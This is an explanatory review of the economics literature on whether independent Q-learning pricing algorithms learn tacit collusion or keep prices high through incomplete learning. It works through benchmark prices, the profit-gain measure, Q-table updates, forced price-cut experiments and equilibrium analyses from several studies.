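# Do independent AI pricing and contracting agents learn to collude or to compete?

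## The question, the benchmarks and how a learning agent sets a price

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the price of a good or service. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades, and online sellers and petrol stations now do too. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing (cited in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). Older programs follow rules that a person wrote. With newer ones, the firm sets an objective, usually profit, and the program learns by trying out prices, recording what each one earned and shifting towards those that did well. Some learning agents choose the terms of a contract instead of a price.

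Suppose two competing sellers let learning programs set their prices. The programs are not told to collude, cannot communicate with each other, and start with no knowledge of demand. The question is whether they learn to compete or to keep prices high. In many simulations, prices settle somewhere between full competition and full collusion, and researchers disagree about why. Calvano and colleagues, whose experiment set off much of the present debate, hold that their programs learned to punish price cuts. Other researchers attribute high prices to programs that failed to learn the competitive outcome, or to how the algorithms are built and paired. The reason matters because a firm would probably soon replace a program that keeps its price high by mistake, since a better one would earn more. The firm would not have that reason to replace a program if cutting the price really would not raise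 profit.

### High prices, punishment and agreement

Some of the disagreement in this debate comes from loose use of the word "collusion". A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive level, whatever its cause. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor. If the government agrees, buyers pay a supracompetitive price, but the regulation keeps it up, so the firms need no collusive arrangement among themselves.

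Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from it, so the high price is the result of collusion rather than the collusion itself. He compares it to a contract that the parties must enforce themselves because no court will. In tacit collusion, firms do this without agreement or communication, and each seller keeps its price up because it expects its rival to punish a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) draws two requirements for punishment from the theory of repeated games. First, it must enforce a particular path of prices by responding to departures from that path in a way that makes them unprofitable. Second, the threat must be credible, meaning that the punisher does best by carrying it out when the time comes. A rival may lower its price after a cut without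 meeting either requirement.

As Harrington reads US law, courts look for communication between firms when deciding whether there was an unlawful agreement, and treat neither a high price nor the strategy behind it as unlawful in itself. Part of their difficulty is that they cannot observe a human manager's strategy. Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same day may be colluding, or both may be paying more for fuel. A pricing program's rule is stored in code or in a table of numbers, so an investigator can in principle feed the program any history of prices and see what price it sets next.

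### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Economists usually study the question as repeated price competition. In every period both sellers name a price at the same moment, buyers respond, each seller collects its profit, and the same market opens again in the next period. One numerical version has become standard, so much so that Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calls it the workhorse environment of the literature. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each product has quality a = 2, each unit costs 1 to supply, and a parameter μ = 1/4 measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes (the closer μ is to zero, the more readily buyers switch). Seller 1's sales follow the logit formula:

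q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / (1 + exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and q₁ can stand for the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither. Seller 1's profit per period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive price is the price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price when they play the game once. Economists call it the Bertrand-Nash price. With logit demand, a seller that takes its rival's price as given does best at

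p₁ = 1 + μ/(1 − q₁)

and when both sellers satisfy this condition together, both charge 1.4729, each serves about 47 percent of buyers and each earns 0.2229. Competition does not push the price down to cost in this market, because the products differ and some buyers will pay a little more for the one they prefer.

The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products would lose less from raising the price of one than a separate seller would, because many of the buyers who abandon that product would move to the other. The condition becomes p = 1 + μ/(1 − q₁ − q₂). *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the solution as a price of 1.9250 and a profit of 0.3375 for each seller. Compared with competition, profit is 51 percent higher, the price is 31 percent higher, and the share of buyers who purchase from either seller falls from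 94 to 73 percent.

### Measuring the distance between them

Most studies report where the learners ended up as a profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. If both sellers charge 1.78, a price on which the programs in such experiments often settle, each serves about 41 percent of buyers at a margin of 0.78 and earns about 0.323. That is 0.100 more than the competitive profit, out of a possible gain of 0.1146, so Δ is about 0.87.

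A Δ of 0.87 means that the price has gone only 68 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, because profit climbs steeply at first and flattens out near the top. At the midpoint between the benchmarks, a price of about 1.699, each seller earns 0.304 and Δ is already 0.71. Δ therefore overstates how close prices are to monopoly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure the distance in prices instead and find a mean of 0.668. Two sellers who both charged the corresponding price, about 1.775, would have a Δ of about 0.86, so two studies that report 0.67 and 0.86 may be describing the same market.

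The programs in these experiments choose from a fixed menu, commonly fifteen prices running from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The exact competitive price is not on the menu, and sellers who both pick the nearest price above it have a Δ of about 0.12. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers who draw prices from this menu at random earn 0.2799 each on average, which is a Δ of about 0.50 without any learning. They also object that Δ does not measure strategy. Two sellers who charged the monopoly price every day without observing each other would have a Δ of 1, even though any rival could undercut them without retaliation. Studies also compute Δ from profits after learning has finished, which leaves out what the sellers gained or lost while learning.

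### Why a seller might leave a profitable price cut alone

The logic of punishment is easiest to follow with only two prices on the menu, the competitive price of 1.4729 ("low") and the monopoly price of 1.9250 ("high"). A seller's profit in one period is then:

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges low** | 0.2229 | 0.3679 |
| **Seller charges high** | 0.1180 | 0.3375 |

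This is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns more this period by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. If the rival charges the high price, the seller earns 0.3679 by charging low and 0.3375 by charging high. If the rival charges the low price, the seller earns 0.2229 by charging low and 0.1180 by charging high. Yet both sellers earn more when both charge high than when both charge low. If they met only once, both would charge low.

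Repetition changes the calculation if the sellers care about the future. The discount factor δ is the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.95, the value in most of these experiments, a unit of profit counts for 0.95 if it arrives next period, 0.9025 if it arrives the period after, and about half if it arrives in fourteen periods. A profit of 0.3375 in every period from now on is worth 0.3375/(1 − 0.95), or 6.75, today.

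Suppose each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price if their prices differed. As long as neither cuts its price, both keep charging the high one. If one seller cuts, both charge the low price for one period and then, because their prices match again, return to the high price. The seller that cuts earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 in that period, a gain of 0.0304. In the punishment period it earns 0.2229 instead of 0.3375, a loss of 0.1146, or 0.1089 when discounted at δ = 0.95. The cut therefore reduces the seller's discounted profit by 0.0785, so one period of punishment is enough to deter it. The threat is also credible, because a seller that expects its rival to charge the low price during the punishment does best by charging it too.

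The same sum shows that this takes little patience, because the loss outweighs the gain whenever 0.1146 × δ exceeds 0.0304, i.e. whenever δ is above 0.2653. The two-price menu understates the gain from cheating, however. A seller free to choose any price would answer a monopoly-pricing rival with about 1.66 and earn about 0.412, a gain of 0.074. If the punishment is a single period at the competitive price, deterring that cut requires a δ of about 0.65. If the punishment is competitive pricing for ever afterwards (a grim trigger), it requires about 0.40, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues give. A δ of 0.95 is well above all three thresholds.

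The arithmetic shows that high prices can hold, but not that they will. If each seller expects the other to charge a low price whatever happens, each does best to charge a low price too, and they can compete indefinitely at any discount factor. Theory allows both outcomes, and which one a pair of learning programs reaches depends on how they learn.

### How Q-learning works

The algorithm in most of these experiments is Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a table. Each row is a state, meaning a situation the learner can recognise, and each column is an available price. The entry Q(s, p) is the learner's current estimate of everything it will earn, discounted to the present, if it charges price p in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each period the learner revises one entry:

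new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (π + δ × max Q(s′, p′))

Here, π is the profit just earned, s′ is the learner's new state, and δ is the discount factor. The term max Q(s′, p′) is the highest entry in the row for s′, which is the learner's estimate of the best future value it can reach from that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If α is 0 the estimate never changes, and if α is 1 the new experience replaces the old estimate entirely.

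An example with two prices, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 shows the equation at work. Calvano and colleagues fill the starting table with what each price would earn for ever against a rival that picks at random. A low price would average 0.2954 per period, worth 5.908 in all, and a high price 0.2278, worth 4.555. The learner therefore begins with a preference for the low price in every state. Suppose that both sellers charged high last period, and that the learner, by way of experiment, charges high again. The rival does the same. The steps are:

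- The learner earns 0.3375, and the new state is once more "both high", where the best entry is 5.908.
- The experience is worth 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908 = 5.950.
- The new entry is 0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × 5.950 = 4.764.

The estimate for the high price has risen from 4.555 to 4.764, and no other entry has changed. Since 4.764 is still far below the low price's estimate of 5.908, the learner will go back to the low price the next time it follows its table. If nothing else in the table changed, it would take 22 such updates for the high price's estimate to exceed the low price's.

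If the rival had charged the low price in that period, the learner would have earned only 0.1180 and the new entry would have been 4.731, which is also higher than before, even though the rival had just undercut the learner. One period's profit is small compared with the value of all later periods, so a single result changes the table very little, and a learner needs many visits to the same entry before the differences between prices show.

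The equation has no term for a rival or a threat, so punishment enters only through the new state. If the learner cuts its price from "both high", the next state is "I was low, my rival was high". If the rival tends to respond with a low price, the entries for that state fall, and later updates then lower the entry for cutting in "both high". Against a rival that follows the one-period punishment rule exactly, the correct entries in "both high" are 6.75 for staying high and 6.67 for cutting. When economists say that a Q-learner expects punishment, they can only mean that its table contains a gap of this kind, which here is little more than one percent.

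### Exploration, memory and a rival that is also learning

A learner updates only the entries it visits, so if it always chose the price with the highest entry, it might never discover that another price is better. It therefore has to explore, usually by choosing the best-rated price with probability 1 − ε and a random price from the menu with probability ε, the exploration rate. Harrington notes that as the learner improves, a random experiment becomes more costly and less likely to turn up anything useful, so it makes sense to experiment less over time. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink as exp(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets the speed. At the β they examine most closely, 4 × 10⁻⁶, the learner still chooses at random two times in three after 100,000 periods and about one time in fifty after a million.

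Memory determines which situations the learner can tell apart. In the standard set-up, it remembers only the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. With two possible prices, there are four states and eight table entries. A complete pricing rule specifies one price for each state, so there are sixteen possible rules. With fifteen prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries, and adding a third seller takes the table past 50,000 entries. A learner with no memory cannot punish its rival, because it cannot make today's price depend on what the rival did yesterday. One period of memory is enough for the rule worked through above. It is also enough for a version of the grim trigger that charges the high price only after both sellers charged it, but that rule works poorly with exploration. One random cut sends both sellers to the low price, and they stay there until both experiment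 with the high price in the same period.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single Q-learner's table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under several conditions. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. Average rewards and the probabilities of moving between states must depend only on the current state and the learner's own action.

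A second learner breaks the last of these conditions. What a seller earns from a high price depends on what its rival charges, and the rival's rule changes as the rival learns. The table below gives the correct entries for the state "both high" against three different rivals, assuming best play afterwards:

| Rival's rule | Value of charging high | Value of charging low | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
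| Always low | 4.35 | 4.46 | Low |
| One-period punishment | 6.75 | 6.67 | High |
| Always high | 7.33 | 7.36 | Low |

A rival that is still learning may pass through rules like all three of these. By the time the learner has a good estimate for one row, the rival may have switched to another rule, leaving some of the learner's stored estimates out of date. The rival's random experiments also add noise, so more exploration by one seller makes learning harder for the other, as Calvano and colleagues point out. The usual experimental settings also depart from the theorem because they hold α fixed and let exploration die away after a finite number of random visits to each entry. A programmer could change those settings, but the rival's changing behaviour is inherent in the problem.

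No general result therefore guarantees that two Q-learners will settle on fixed strategies, or that those strategies will be best replies to each other. Harrington notes that they could settle on competitive prices or on rules that punish. Researchers have to run the simulation to find out. Calvano and colleagues stop a run once neither learner's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, and only then examine each learner's final rule, called its limit strategy.

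## The case that algorithms learn to collude

A program that charges 1.78 when the competitive price is about 1.47 may be missing a chance to earn more by cutting its price, or a cut may be unprofitable because its rival would respond by cutting too. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices in their simulations stay high mainly because cutting would be unprofitable, and that the programs learned this by trial and error.

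Earlier simulations had left the matter unclear. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak studied Q-learners that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The programs restricted output, which pushes prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profit, and the threat of punishment cannot deter such programs. Calvano and colleagues suspected that those programs had simply failed to learn. In a 2019 column, they wrote that sceptics explained high prices in other simulations the same way and expected the problem to fade as AI improved. To answer the sceptics, an experiment had to examine the pricing rules that the programs learned as well as the prices they charged.

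### The experiment

Calvano and colleagues simulate two Q-learners competing in the standard logit market, with fifteen prices, one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95. They vary the learning rate α and the speed β at which exploration declines, testing 100 values of α between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 values of β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Random exploration reaches each of the 3,375 table entries about 450 times at the lowest β but only about four times at the highest, which they regard as barely enough for decent learning.

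The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each of the grid's 10,000 combinations, or ten million simulated markets in all. They counted a session as converged once strategies had not changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions met that test. They stopped any others after a billion periods.

The average profit gain Δ lies between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole grid. It tends to be highest when α and β are both low, which makes the programs revise their estimates slowly and explore a lot, but it falls if either setting is too low. Prices are almost always above the competitive level and seldom as high as the monopoly price. Random pricing would give a Δ of only about 0.50, so the menu alone does not explain these results.

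For closer study they chose one point on the grid, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where random exploration reaches each entry about twenty times. The average Δ there is 0.849. Sessions end in different ways, even though the two programs start out identical. Both sellers settle on constant prices in 64 percent of sessions, but they settle on the same price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 24 percent they alternate between two pairs of prices, perhaps because the price they would otherwise settle on is not among those available, and in the remaining 12 percent they go through longer cycles.

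### Checking for missed profit

A Q-learner's table may be out of date, so Calvano and colleagues calculate the correct values. They hold one seller's final rule fixed, so that the other faces a stable problem, and solve a system of linear equations for the true long-run value of every price in every state. They then compare the best possible reply with the rule the program learned. If each seller's rule is a best reply to the other's in the states the session visits, the two are in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. If a rule is not a best reply, they express the forgone payoff as a percentage.

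At the chosen settings, 50.5 percent of sessions end in such an equilibrium, and the average payoff forgone over all sessions is 0.2 percent. That average does not exceed 1.2 percent anywhere on the grid. Many of the other sessions miss equilibrium because the ideal price lies between two prices on the menu and the program has picked the slightly worse one.

Profits are slightly higher in sessions that end in equilibrium, where the programs overlook no opportunities. The average Δ in these sessions is 0.854, against 0.849 for all sessions, which implies about 0.844 for those that miss equilibrium. The difference is tiny, but if overlooked opportunities kept prices up, as the sceptics suggest, prices and profits should be lower in the sessions that reach equilibrium.

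Equilibrium occurs in 67 percent of sessions with constant prices, 29 percent of those that alternate between two pairs of prices, and under 3 percent of those with longer cycles. Not every replication reproduces the overall rate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated exact best replies for 1,024 trained pairs of sellers and found that in all but one, at least one seller could still have gained something by switching strategy.

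The check also covers only the states that the sellers visit, but whether a threat is credible depends on how they would behave in states that normally never occur. Hardly any of the learned pairs of rules are best replies in all 225 states. The average shortfall over all states is less than 2 percent, so the programs come fairly close to rational behaviour there too. But the evidence that the threat is credible is weaker than the evidence that staying at the high price is profitable.

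If a rival charged 1.78 whatever happened, a seller would do best to undercut it, at about 1.60. So if staying at 1.78 is a best reply, as it must be in equilibrium, the rival's rule must respond to a price cut in some way that makes cutting unattractive.

### Forcing a price cut

To observe that response, Calvano and colleagues make one program cheat. This forced-deviation test starts only when learning is over, and it runs as follows:

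1. In period 0 both sellers charge the prices on which they have settled.
2. In period 1 the researchers override one program and impose a lower price. The rival has no warning and charges its usual price.
3. In period 2 both programs set their own prices again, each applying its learned rule to the prices of period 1.
4. The researchers follow prices until they settle, add up the deviator's discounted profit, and compare it with what the deviator would have earned without the cut.

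A starting price of 1.78 is the most common case among sessions in which both sellers settled on the same price. From there, the rival cuts its price by about 13 percent in period 2, to roughly 1.54. The size of the original cut hardly matters. In their 2019 column the researchers had described the punishments as proportional to the deviation, but the published figures show only a slight and irregular tendency of that kind. What does vary is the deviator's own next move, as the results for a starting price of 1.78 in the paper and its online appendix by Calvano and colleagues show:

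| Price imposed in period 1 | Deviator's price in period 2, compared with period 1 | Average length of the punishment | Change in deviator's discounted profit | Share of cuts that do not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 9% higher | 5.9 periods | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 3% higher | 5.7 periods | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 2% lower | 5.7 periods | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 5% lower | 5.6 periods | −3% | 98% |
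| 1.74 | 11% lower | 5.6 periods | −3% | 98% |

Whatever price the researchers impose, the deviator charges about 1.55 to 1.58 in period 2, close to its rival's price. Both sellers then return to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods of the cut.

The 3 or 4 percent that a deviator loses is a share of all its future profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, that total is worth twenty periods of normal profit, so the loss amounts to 60 to 80 percent of one period's earnings. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.32 per period when both charge 1.78. A deviator that cuts its price to 1.62 earns about 0.35 while its rival's price is still high, a gain of 0.03. In the next period, with both prices near 1.55, it earns about 0.25, or 0.07 less than usual. That loss is already about twice the gain, and prices stay low for several more periods before they recover.

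More than 95 percent of forced price cuts are unprofitable, according to the main paper. The appendix reports 93.6 percent for the whole experiment when the deviating algorithm makes the cut that is most profitable in the short run. Prices follow a similar pattern when the cut lasts five periods instead of one.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with their own programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to cut its price for one period, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 98.2 percent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. Frick, who used a newer learning algorithm, found rewards and punishments in every retained run that reached equilibrium play, with less variation from run to run than under Q-learning. The price movements are therefore not in serious doubt, but researchers disagree about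 how to interpret them.

### Why the authors call it punishment

Calvano and colleagues have several reasons to think that winning back customers doesn't fully explain why a rival lowers its price after a cut.

In period 2, the only prices the deviator can take into account are its own low price and its rival's high one. If its rule responded only to the rival, it would go straight back to 1.78, because the rival has not yet done anything unusual. Instead it charges around 1.55. Calvano and colleagues call this reaction to its own earlier price "a distinctive sign of genuine collusion", since a seller has a reason to stay low only if its rival is about to cut. In the Q-table, the row for a low own price and a high rival price gives high prices a poor value, because the rival usually charged a low price when the learner tried them there.

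Another sign is what the researchers call overshooting. When they force a price cut of only 2 percent, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to around 1.55 in the next period. If prices were merely drifting back to a resting point, they would rise from 1.74 to 1.78. A further fall before the recovery makes sense if its purpose is to make cheating unprofitable.

The argument rules out a smooth drift back to the old price, but it is less decisive against other mechanical explanations. Calvano and colleagues note that a Q-table ignores how close prices are to each other. A program may therefore have learned very different responses to prices of 1.74 and 1.78 and to prices of 1.78 and 1.78. This makes a large jump after a small disturbance less surprising than it would be under a rule that varied smoothly with price.

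Harsher punishment also goes with higher profit. Across the grid, the correlation between the size of the rival's price cut and Δ is 0.76. We would expect this if punishment supports high prices, but settings that allow better learning could also raise both punishment and profit.

The researchers then examine the sellers' complete pricing rules, not only their responses to single price cuts. Each seller conditions only on last period's prices, so under a given pair of rules each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. In 92 percent of sessions, every starting pair eventually leads back to the long-run prices. The median return takes five periods, and few take more than ten. In the session they plot in detail, the sellers first move towards low, similar prices and then raise them, even when both have departed from the usual price at once. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues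 (2020), in a policy article for *Science* written with Harrington, take the price war's short duration as evidence that it exists to support high prices, since competition would have no reason to end after a few periods. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, call the sequence of reward, retaliation and eventual forgiveness "the hallmark of collusion".

The need for forgiveness also explains why permanent retaliation, known as the grim trigger, never appears in these experiments. It works poorly when sellers explore by picking random prices. At the chosen settings, even after a million periods, one seller or the other still picks a random price about once every 28 periods, which could set off the punishment. The punishment would end only when both sellers randomly picked the high price in the same period, which would happen about once in 670,000 periods.

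The learned rules are closer to Abreu's "stick-and-carrot" strategy, in which a short, severe punishment precedes a return to cooperation, but their punishments are milder. Prices stay well above the competitive level during the punishment and recover gradually instead of all at once.

### Sellers that take turns

Calvano and colleagues assume that both sellers set their prices at the same time. In practice, one seller often changes its price while the other's is already posted. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, tested Q-learning in that kind of market. Because the market and the algorithm both differ from Calvano and colleagues', the results are separate evidence that such programs can learn to collude.

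The two sellers in Klein's experiment take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two periods. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make. The cheaper seller serves the whole market and sells 1 − p units at price p; if their prices are equal, the sellers split the sales. The main version allows seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each seller bases its price only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 entries instead of 3,375. Klein sets α at 0.3 and δ at 0.95 and runs 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each. Exploration falls from 100 percent at the start to 0.1 percent halfway through and almost to zero by the end.

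Joint profit is highest when both sellers charge 0.5, which gives each 0.125 per period. When sellers take turns setting prices, pricing at cost is not a stable outcome for patient sellers, because one can gain by raising its price sharply and letting the other undercut it. Klein therefore uses as the competitive benchmark the most competitive pattern that theory allows for patient sellers, in which they undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again. This gives each seller about 0.061.

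In 667 of the 1,000 runs, the sellers reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, meaning that their profits were above that benchmark and neither could do better against the other's rule. In 241 of those runs they earned the maximum joint profit, and Klein then forced a price cut in these runs. The short-run gain from undercutting is larger than in the logit market, because a seller that cuts its price from 0.5 to one third captures every buyer and earns 0.222 instead of 0.125 until the rival replies. Even so, the cut set off a downward spiral in prices that left the deviating seller worse off overall. In each run, prices jumped straight back to 0.5 after several periods. Because the jumps came at different times, the average price across runs recovers gradually, as prices do in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

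Klein finds a higher share of equilibria than Calvano and colleagues, with a much smaller table that a program can learn more thoroughly. The evidence for punishment also differs a little, because a seller in this market cannot condition on its own past price. The self-reactive behaviour that Calvano and colleagues treat as distinctive therefore cannot occur in the same form. The spiral of price cuts deters cheating, but part of it may be ordinary competition for the next period's buyers, since undercutting a rival's already posted low price can bring in sales at once.

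The result also depends on how many prices are available. When Klein divided the same range into 24 steps instead of six, almost none of the runs ended in equilibrium. Most settled into Edgeworth cycles, in which the price falls in small steps and then jumps. Average profit stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the same seller always made the costly jump while the other took advantage of it. The seller making the jump could have earned more with a different rule. By Klein's own definition this is not collusion, even though buyers still pay too much.

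Timing also affects what algorithms learn in the logit market. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) keeps Calvano and colleagues' market parameters but changes when sellers can adjust their prices. At one setting of the timing parameter, the maps of learned rules closely resemble Calvano and colleagues', with a low-price state that sellers pass through before returning to higher prices. At another setting, one version of the algorithm shows no sign of a reward-punishment scheme.

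### What the authors leave open

Calvano and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, though the researchers did not try to make learning fast. Profit gains were smaller but still substantial with more sellers, unequal costs or uncertain demand. The researchers changed these features one at a time, however, so the simulated markets remain simple.

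One objection is that costs can change for only one seller. If a rival lowers its price, it may be cheating or just paying less for supplies, and a program that cannot tell the difference may punish at the wrong moment. Later simulations have addressed part of this problem. Assad and colleagues report that collusion still emerged when each seller knew only its own costs, and also when sellers observed each other's prices imperfectly.

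All the competing programs were Q-learners, and two programs of the same type may coordinate more easily. Klein says firms are unlikely to rely on pure Q-learning, which requires long and costly experimentation and may have to relearn its behaviour when a competitor enters or demand shifts. Neither experiment shows in general why the programs learn these rules, and Calvano and colleagues call for further research on the learning dynamics.

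*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, separates "genuine" collusion, where fear of retaliation keeps prices up, from "spurious" collusion, where the programs overlook a chance to earn more. The researchers accept that Q-learners sometimes collude spuriously, and attribute this mainly to one way of exploring. They argue that with enough random exploration, programs without memory or patience learn to price competitively, and the high prices of patient programs with memory are genuinely collusive.

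The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot explain one result. Their programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it, even though a rival's increase sends customers their way. A grim trigger strategy also punishes increases, so the behaviour is compatible with collusion in theory, but it is harder to see why a program that learns only from its own profits would acquire it. The appendix to the 2020 paper shows a milder response to increases than to large cuts, and the *Science* article lists a stronger reaction to cuts than to increases as one of the marks of collusion.

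## The case that high prices come from incomplete learning

Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008) found that Q-learners restricted output even without memory or foresight, though usually by less than a full cartel would. The threat of punishment therefore cannot explain their restraint. Several researchers suspect that many high prices in later experiments arose similarly, because the programs stopped experimenting before they found that a lower price would earn them more.

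### High prices without the means to punish

Two years earlier, Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, had worked out how this can happen when two Q-learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma. In a pricing game, each learner's table would have two entries, one for the high price and one for the low price. Waltman and Kaymak set the learning rate α to 1, so each entry is the profit that the price earned the last time the learner tried it. They also assume that the learners experiment very rarely.

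Suppose both sellers charge the low price. A seller that tries the high price alone loses sales and immediately returns to the low price, so the pair can discover the benefit of high prices only if both try them in the same period. Once both charge the high price, a single experiment with the low price is enough to end the arrangement, because the seller that tries it earns more and keeps charging it, and its rival soon lowers its price too.

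If each seller explores at random 1 percent of the time (ε = 0.01), the two try the high price together about once in 40,000 periods, while one or the other cuts from the high price about once in 100. The imbalance grows as ε approaches zero, and Waltman and Kaymak prove that the sellers then charge the low price almost all the time, whatever the payoffs.

Their 2008 learners used Boltzmann exploration instead, in which a learner seldom tries an option that looks much worse than its favourite. High prices can then last, but only if the gain to each seller when both charge high instead of low is more than twice what a seller loses by being the only one to charge high. In the two-price version of the logit market, the gain is 0.1146, which is less than twice the loss of 0.1049, so by this test the sellers would compete.

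Waltman and Kaymak also simulated learners with lower learning rates and fading exploration, running each setting 50 times for 500,000 periods. In one game, each seller earned 9 if both charged the high price and 1 if both charged the low price. If one seller undercut the other, it earned 10 and its rival earned nothing. With Boltzmann exploration, both sellers ended on the high price in at least 48 of the 50 runs at every learning rate. With random exploration, they did so in none of the runs at a learning rate of 1, consistent with the proof, but in 30 runs at 0.2 and 48 at 0.05.

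*On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) argues that results like those 48 runs would not last if random exploration continued. The paper extends Dolgopolov's result for the prisoner's dilemma to a wider class of games, including price competition between identical products. If programs without memory keep exploring at a tiny constant rate, only the lowest price survives in the long run. Xu and Zhao therefore attribute high prices to insufficient learning. In their simulations with constant exploration, however, the programs reached the competitive outcome only when the discount factor δ was below about 0.75, and most experiments set it at 0.95. Programs that patient may take a very long time to reach the theorem's long-run outcome.

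Xu and Zhao also explain how giving weight to future profit can lead programs with no memory to high prices. Each update adds an estimate of future profit to the entry for the price just charged, and that estimate is too high early in training, when both sellers mostly pick prices at random. Undercutting then earns less than the inflated estimates, even for the seller that wins the whole market, so both sellers abandon low prices, jump to higher ones and start undercutting again. If they happen to land on the same high price when exploration has almost stopped, they may stay there.

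Calvano and colleagues claim, based on a 2023 test, that enough random exploration prevents such failures. Two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2. Programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Calvano and colleagues suggest that Waltman and Kaymak's programs failed because their exploration faded too quickly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because how a program explores can matter as much as how long it explores. In the 2006 proof, Boltzmann exploration never stops, and high prices still prevail if the payoffs favour them.

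None of these proofs covers programs that remember the last period's prices, which are the kind that produced the evidence for learned punishment. Den Boer and colleagues studied such programs in a market simple enough to check every possible rule.

### Sixteen rules and three equilibria

They used the two-price menu from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which gives each seller sixteen possible rules and makes 256 pairs of rules to check. With fifteen prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to check.

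Den Boer and colleagues count a pair as an equilibrium if each rule is a best reply to the other after every possible combination of last period's prices, allowing for the rival's random experiments. Three pairs can pass this test, and in each of them both sellers follow the same rule:

| Rule | After both charged high | After the prices differed | After both charged low | Can be an equilibrium at δ = 0.95 if |
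|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Low | Low | Low | ε has any value |
| Grim trigger | High | Low | Low | ε is below 0.515 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | High | Low | High | ε is below 0.292 |

Win-stay-lose-shift is the one-period punishment rule from the earlier worked example. Den Boer and colleagues call both this rule and grim trigger collusive because each rewards a high price and punishes a low one. They note that only win-stay-lose-shift qualifies if collusion must survive a random price cut.

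### Why collusion has to wait

A threat deters a price cut only if the rival's next price depends on what the seller does now. While the rival picks most of its prices at random, that dependence is weak.

Suppose two sellers follow win-stay-lose-shift and have just charged the high price. Without random experiments, the immediate gain from a price cut is 0.0304 and the discounted loss is 0.1089. If the rival explores half the time, it departs from its rule in one period out of four, because half of its random choices happen to match the rule. The immediate gain then rises to about 0.049, because a low price also protects the seller if its rival happens to charge low. The discounted loss falls to about 0.011, because the rival rewards and punishes much less reliably, so cutting is clearly better. The gain and loss are equal at an exploration rate of ε = 0.292, the limit in the table.

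Den Boer and colleagues prove more generally that, for any discount factor, there is a level of exploration above which no collusive equilibrium exists. Above that level, each seller does best to charge the price that earns the most against a rival that picks prices at random. On the fifteen-price menu, that price is about 1.58.

In their main experiment, ε falls as exp(−βt) with β = 10⁻⁴, faster than in the main fifteen-price experiment by Calvano and colleagues, because a table with eight entries needs less exploration. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium at period 6,633 and win-stay-lose-shift at period 12,308. Behavior in the 1,000 simulations closely matches these dates. Until period 6,633, a growing share of pairs plays always-defect. Grim trigger then starts to spread slowly, and hardly any pairs play win-stay-lose-shift until period 12,308.

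Even then, cooperation depends on a series of chance events. Most sellers have learned by this point to charge the low price in every situation, so the state "both high" arises only if both experiment with the high price in the same period. The chance of that is ε²/4, which is about 1 in 47 at period 12,308 and 1 in 12,000 by period 40,000.

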